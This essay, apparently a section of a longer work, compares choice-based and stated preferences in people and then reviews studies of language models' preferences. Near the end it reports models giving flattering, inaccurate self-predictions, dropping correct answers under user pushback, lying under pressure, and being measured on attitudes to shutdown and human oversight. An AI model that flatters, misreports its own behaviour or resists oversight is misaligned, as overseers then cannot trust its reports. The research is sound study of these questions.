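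Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They too found that people want to follow the axioms, but they found evidence for only two of the six that people regard violations as mistakes. These were transitivity and the requirement that someone who picks an option from three would still pick it if one of the other two were removed. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

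An experiment in Bonn gave a different answer. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they would have alone, so they left the absurd ones out. They also displayed the gambles in a way that let people see why they might want to break a rule. In one problem, a hundred-sided die decides between these prizes:

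| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. An expected-utility maximiser who likes money must therefore take the first. But in one possible outcome, someone who takes the first gamble gets nothing and knows she could have had €30, so a person who hates regret may prefer the second.

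Herweg and colleagues studied four axioms, which did not include the general independence axiom. On average, 61% of the 237 participants in the main analysis selected each axiom. The study classed a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

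The count of intentional violations may be too high, because it includes participants who never selected an axiom, broke it, and then changed nothing. Some of them may just have been tired. It is still hard to explain all the intentional cases this way, and together the experiments suggest that people's judgments of their own choices depend on how the problem is presented. Stating an abstract rule makes consistency more appealing, while showing a table of prizes makes people think about possible regret. Savage recommended checking one's preferences against the axioms, but people can construct the resulting preference during the check itself.

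### The same anomalies without any risk

We can also look for mistakes by giving people a problem with a right answer. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants valued ordinary gambles and riskless versions of them. For example, the riskless version of a 10% chance of $25 was a certain payment of 10% of $25, or $2.50. That payment is worth $2.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk.

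Participants in Oprea's experiment misvalued riskless payments in the same ways as gambles, and often by as much. They put too much weight on small percentages, as people do when they overpay for a small chance of a prize, and they seemed averse to losses where no loss was possible. Those who made larger errors with the riskless payments also showed stronger anomalies with gambles. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour economists attribute to risk preferences comes from mistakes people make on complicated problems.

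In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argued that a confusing design had produced the resemblance. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The other quarter mostly valued the riskless payments correctly. Oprea replied that the link between a person's errors in the two tasks was about as strong among participants who had made no errors in training.

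People who understand the task may make far fewer errors with riskless payments, and the errors that remain may still come from habits that also affect how they value gambles. But even a strong link between these errors and their valuations of gambles would not show that the valuations are entirely mistaken. For example, someone who is bad at percentages may also dislike risk, and she would still dislike it after her arithmetic was corrected.

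### Which preference counts

An adviser or a government that wants to give people what they prefer has to do something when the evidence conflicts. John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues offered a checklist in 2008. They distinguished the preferences that would explain a person's choices from the preferences that represent her actual interests, and named five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ:

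- she let something happen rather than choosing it;
- the decision was complicated;
- she had little experience of such decisions;
- someone was marketing one of the options to her;
- the costs and benefits came at different times.

In such cases, they recommended combining several kinds of evidence rather than replacing choices with statements. This evidence includes what people choose when they must decide actively, what they choose after long experience, and what they say they want. The checklist is useful because it gives reasons for doubting a choice that don't depend on whether the observer approves of it, but it does not show how to weigh the remaining evidence.

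Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a stricter rule. They separate the options a person has from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day or the wording of the question. One option counts as better for her than another only if she never, under any admissible conditions, chooses the second when the first is available. A choice is inadmissible if, for example, she misunderstood what was on offer.

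In a coffee mug experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, the median student who could have either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. The median student who already had the mug would not sell it for less than $7.12. Suppose one woman would give both answers, depending on the situation. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the mug is better for her than $2, and $10 is better than the mug. The mug and $5 have no ranking, because she would choose the mug in one situation and the money in the other. This avoids inventing a preference, but the more her choices depend on the situation, the fewer recommendations the rule supports. An adviser can rank more options by excluding some of her choices, but then most of the disagreement is about which ones to exclude.

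Other economists try to correct the choices. They ask what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control, and treat the answer as her true preference. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists have found no such agent, and it isn't clear what it would choose. The woman with the mug need not have made any error of reasoning, so correcting for errors would not tell us whether the mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12 to her.

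Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks an expensive tariff because she can't work out which is cheapest, we can assume she would rather pay less. This case is easy because prices rank the tariffs independently of her judgment. There is no such ranking for mugs, or for an apple and a chocolate bar.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each binge. We can infer that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that some part of her has already worked this out.

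Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, gives a fuller defence by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. On the first, a preference is rational if it results from the right mental process, so purification does require something inside the person that carries out that process. On the second, attitudes are rational if they fit together, whatever produced them. Beck takes a person's purified preferences to be the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent. On this view, they need not already exist in her mind, just as a teacher can correct a sentence without believing that the pupil had the correct version in mind.

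Beck's defence answers the charge that purification relies on false psychology, but it doesn't solve the problem of the mug. The woman would be coherent if she valued the mug at the same amount in both situations, whether that was $3.12, $5 or $7.12. Someone who made the Allais choices could likewise become coherent by changing either choice. In Hausman's example, regret and a concern for health favour one correction over the other. If a person's other attitudes don't favour a particular correction, an adviser can't work out what that person prefers from coherence alone.

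### A default pension contribution

Suppose Nadia works for a company that enrols its employees in a pension, to which they can contribute any percentage of their salary up to 15%. At her first office, the company set her contribution at 3%, and she left it there. At her second, it started her at 8%, and she left that too. At her third, she had to choose a rate before her first payday, and she chose 7%. In a survey, she said she would like to save 10%. She is about to move again, and the company wants to start her on the rate she prefers.

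| Approach | Recommended starting rate |
|---|---|
| Take her statement as decisive | 10% |
| Take every choice at face value | None, since she chose a different rate each time |
| Beshears and colleagues | Between 7% and 10%, with little weight on the rates she left alone |
| Bernheim and Rangel, all choices admissible | None, since her choices don't rank 3%, 7% and 8% |
| Bernheim and Rangel, only the active choice admissible | 7% |
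| Purification | The rate she would choose with full attention and self-control, perhaps 10% |
| Beck's version of purification | The single rate that best fits her other attitudes |
| Infante and colleagues | None, since she may have no true rate to find |

Nadia never chose 10% when 3% was available. If we admit all three choices and consider no other situations, 3% therefore counts as better for her than 10% under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, although she says the opposite. The ranking disappears if we suppose that she would also have left a starting rate of 10% alone, which seems likely.

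Beck's approach gives different answers depending on what else is true of Nadia. If she intends to save 10% and believes she must fill in a form to do so, but doesn't intend to fill it in, her attitudes are incoherent. She could fix this by filling in the form or by giving up the plan. Filling in the form fits her better if she regrets every month in which she saves 3%. Giving up the plan might fit her better if she forgot about the survey as soon as she had answered it.

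Infante and colleagues discuss how to define and measure welfare, but not what employers should do. Sugden has argued elsewhere for giving people opportunities rather than trying to satisfy their corrected preferences. The company could follow this advice by making the rate very easy to change, but it would still have to set a starting rate for Nadia or make her choose one.

A good recommendation depends on why Nadia left the earlier rates alone. She may have put off the form, as someone with a slight bias towards the present might do for years, and then the 3% and 8% are hardly evidence of her preferences about retirement. Or she may have taken each starting rate as the company's advice. Her behaviour would then be consistent, since she followed advice both times, but the company would be asking her for a preference that she expected it to supply. The company could test this by telling new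 employees that it had picked their starting rates at random. Employees who would otherwise have taken the rate as advice should then change it more often.

The company could also offer her an increase that begins with her next pay rise, so that agreeing doesn't reduce her pay today. In 2004, Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported on such a plan, offered to employees who had turned down an adviser's suggestion to save more immediately. Of these employees, 78% joined, and their average contribution rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months. Joining took a deliberate decision, so it is some evidence that people who say they want to save more mean it. Staying in the plan is weaker evidence because it took no effort, and the same employees might also have stayed at 3.5% by default.

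## Whether language models act on the preferences they state

Researchers can ask a person what she wants, offer her hypothetical choices and watch what she does, but she will remember her earlier answers and may try to be consistent with them. Language models largely avoid this problem because each conversation can start with no memory of the last. A researcher can therefore repeat a question thousands of times, reword it, or replace it with a real task. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, add that a model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's, because researchers can observe the computation that selects an option from a menu.

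Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model might rank outcomes sensibly because it has learned what people value, whether or not it has preferences of its own.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question described two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

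Their method treats the utility of each outcome as slightly different every time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a parrot has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the parrot 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the answers. As with rewards inferred from an agent's random errors, the distances between utilities depend on the assumed form of the errors.

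Larger models answered more consistently, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". But a coherent ranking is not enough to establish this, since the imaginary agent that always acted against its word also had a coherent ranking.

### Rewards that did not improve the work

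Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' answers about four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The utilities predicted answers not used in the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average. Some rankings were probably not what the developers intended. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

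Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman used similar contests to test other changes to the instructions:

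| First entry | Second entry | Contests won by first entry, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward | Dispreferred reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred reward | Standard reward (care at a children's hospital) | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Standard reward and a request for effort | Standard reward only | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
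| Harmful cause as reward | No reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred reward didn't reliably help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The request for effort helped in 25, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Preferred rewards also didn't help more when the gap in utility was larger, or when the models could reason before writing an essay. A small effect is still possible, because the judges declared a tie in 54% of the contests between preferred and dispreferred rewards, and a finer measure of quality might have found a difference.

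Expected utility theory doesn't always predict more effort for a better reward. An agent that doesn't mind effort should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing, even the rescue of a single cockroach. But the models weren't doing their best. If they do mind effort, a better reward should usually make them work harder. So if the models believed the promise, the fitted utilities did not guide their work in the way the theory describes. But they may have treated the sponsor as fictional. They did respond to harmful causes, but training to avoid assisting with harm could explain this even if they expected no money to be paid.

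The result is most awkward for someone who thinks that coherent stated preferences settle an agent's values. She can say that the models have these values but lack motivation, but then their utility functions explain little besides their answers to questions about preferences. Someone who identifies preference with choice can treat the answers as a narrow pattern of behaviour that didn't extend to writing essays. A mentalist can say that the fitted function represents what a model judges to be better rather than what it wants, just as an estate agent can rank houses for a client without wanting to live in any of them. Zhou and Ackerman come close to this view when they conclude that the method isn't finding "desires" that motivate models the way equivalent preferences would motivate an animal.

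Zhou and Ackerman did not show that models have no desires. They did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they tested preferences about the world rather than about the work itself. Preferences may also affect some kinds of behaviour but not others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested models without telling them to act on their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman report that the models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

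### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of output, models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

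In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The odds of a model choosing a question were about six times lower if an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues had also let the models write whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of question that people had asked. In a third experiment, models preferred professional and technical work to work in real estate.

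Wang and colleagues compare their design to the incentive-compatible procedures economists use. They criticise an earlier study for describing choices in imaginary trolley accidents as revealed preferences, because those models faced no consequences. The models in their own study did face a consequence, but an incentive-compatible procedure also requires the agent to care about it. Savage's man with the two eggs presumably wanted the dollar, and a person who chooses the longer list of temperatures has to spend more time working, but we don't know whether converting 160 temperatures is any worse for a model than converting 80.

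Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose and take no position on whether models have experiences, so their study best fits the view that preference is a pattern of choice. Someone who takes preferences to be mental states could reply that an aversion to three different kinds of tedious task suggests a common cause. A simpler explanation for the choices among leisure questions is that a model may choose the question whose answer it is already most likely to produce. A defender of stated preferences could point out that each model announced its choice before starting work, as a diner does when ordering. Wang and colleagues did not separately ask the models to describe their tastes, so the study doesn't show whether such descriptions would have matched their choices.

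These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A model can consistently choose metaphors over temperature conversions yet work no harder to save a thousand strangers. PhilGoetz suspected something similar of people who say they care about the far future.

### Different questions, different rankings

If a model has a lasting preference, different ways of asking should give similar answers. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. He used five formats and repeated each five times:

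- a forced choice between two outcomes, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study;
- a prediction of what the model would choose if forced;
- a game in which the model collected points until a penalty, described in numbers, became too severe;
- the same kind of game with the penalty described in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another.

The forced choices and the predictions gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99. The two games also gave similar rankings (0.86). But the forced choices had almost no correlation with the game with numbers (0.01) and a weak negative correlation with the game with words (−0.29), although Hung could not entirely rule out a scoring error in that game.

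Hung then separated the differences between models that held across question formats from those that depended on the format. The format-dependent share was 87.6%, compared with an average of 28% in simulated data where the format made no difference. On a scale where 1 means perfectly reproducible, a model's ranking scored 0.05 when based on a single format asked once, and 0.35 when based on all five formats and all the repetitions.

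These figures concern differences between models, and the main analysis had little difference to measure. It left out three of the eight models, including Claude, because they had given too few usable answers, and the overall rankings of the other five had correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. However, how strongly models favoured or opposed human oversight scored 0.89, which suggests that at least some of their attitudes don't depend on the format.

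Hung's results fit Slovic's view that people often construct preferences when asked. Someone who thinks statements constitute preferences would have to say that a model's utility function changes with the question's format. Someone who believes in stored preferences can reply that some formats are poor measures. In the games, for example, models are told to collect as many points as possible, so when a model stops may partly reflect how closely it follows instructions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Mind the Gap* that forced choices mix genuine preferences with other influences.

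### Generous answers and selfish play

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared one-off choices with behaviour in games. They gave three models 15 tests, most of which economists and psychologists had developed to measure people's concern for others and for the environment. The models also played three games against a partner that followed a rule stated in the instructions.

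In one game, each player decides how many of 10 tokens to contribute to a common fund. If each token contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.6 per token but the pair gains 0.2. A player who cares only about itself will therefore keep its tokens, while one who cares equally about both players will contribute them.

All three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the one-off tests, but close to zero weight in every game. Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict the last round of each game, where a player has no later rounds to plan for. The models consistently earned more for themselves than predicted.

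The researchers also told the models what to prioritize. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.95 in the one-off tests but only 0.42 in a game about sharing a natural resource. A utility function fitted to one game, combined with estimates of the model's typical errors, usually predicted choices in another game at least as well as assuming that the model would follow its instructed priorities perfectly.

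These results favour inferring preferences from conduct, at least for predicting more conduct of the same kind. But the tokens were imaginary in both the games and the tests, so the results don't show that the models were generous in words but selfish with real money. The word "game" and the presence of a partner may have prompted them to play to win. A mentalist can cite whatever carried over from one game to another as evidence of an underlying state. But what carried over may not have been only a preference, since Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from ways of making decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives a general reason to expect this limitation.

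Asking a model about its beliefs can remove part of the ambiguity. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues had models make decisions and state the probabilities of unknown facts, then worked out which costs would best explain the decisions. They therefore didn't have to infer both beliefs and preferences from the same choices, but they did have to trust the models' stated beliefs. According to Wang and colleagues, the models were only moderately coherent.

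### Reporting a hidden preference

A model can report its preferences accurately only if it has definite ones. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave models definite preferences by training them to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines according to five hidden weights on features such as noise and price. The training data showed which machine he would choose but never mentioned the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state the weights.

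Partway through training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Models of the same family with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but they tended to report the opposite of how they chose.

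Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that chose well but reported badly. The similarity between the parts used for the two tasks was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. This is good evidence for the mentalist claim that one inner state can help cause both choices and reports. A behaviourist can reply that the researchers judged the reports by the choices. The inaccurate reporters are a problem for the view that statements settle values, because they stated definite preferences that did not match their choices.

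The experiment shows what is possible rather than what is usual, since the preferences were simple, implanted and attributed to someone else. It's also unclear whose preferences a model's inner states represent. MATS, an AI safety research programme, summarises a study in which researchers found an internal pattern that predicted a model's choices when it acted as a helpful assistant, and could use the pattern to change those choices. They could do the same when the model played an evil character, whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. The pattern helps cause choices, as mentalists would expect, but it seems to represent what the current character prefers rather than one fixed set of values.

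### Describing oneself or describing AI in general

Outside such controlled settings, models seem to know little about themselves in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine tests of behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, or lies under pressure. They measured how often 12 versions of various models did these things in different situations, and compared several ways of predicting the results:

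| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
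| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Models that had seen the test questions predicted their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour, by 0.02. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. When models had only a description, their estimates of harmful behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The strongest models tested did not do detectably better, though the data do not rule out a small improvement.

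Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer from a general picture of how AI assistants behave, learned from text. Vogel gives a similar account of how people know their own minds. On either account, a sincere-sounding first-person answer is weak evidence about the particular speaker. But the models were predicting their conduct, not stating their values, and people can be right about what they want but wrong about what they will do, like some of the employees who planned to save more. A defender of stated preferences can therefore accept the findings, though she gives up much of the practical reason for asking about preferences.

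Atkinson and colleagues' models may have done better because they used the same five weights every time they chose for a character, so the weights were available to report. Blandfort and Pawar think that a tendency spread over many situations may not be represented anywhere when a model answers. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the retrained models were partly describing how they had behaved before retraining.
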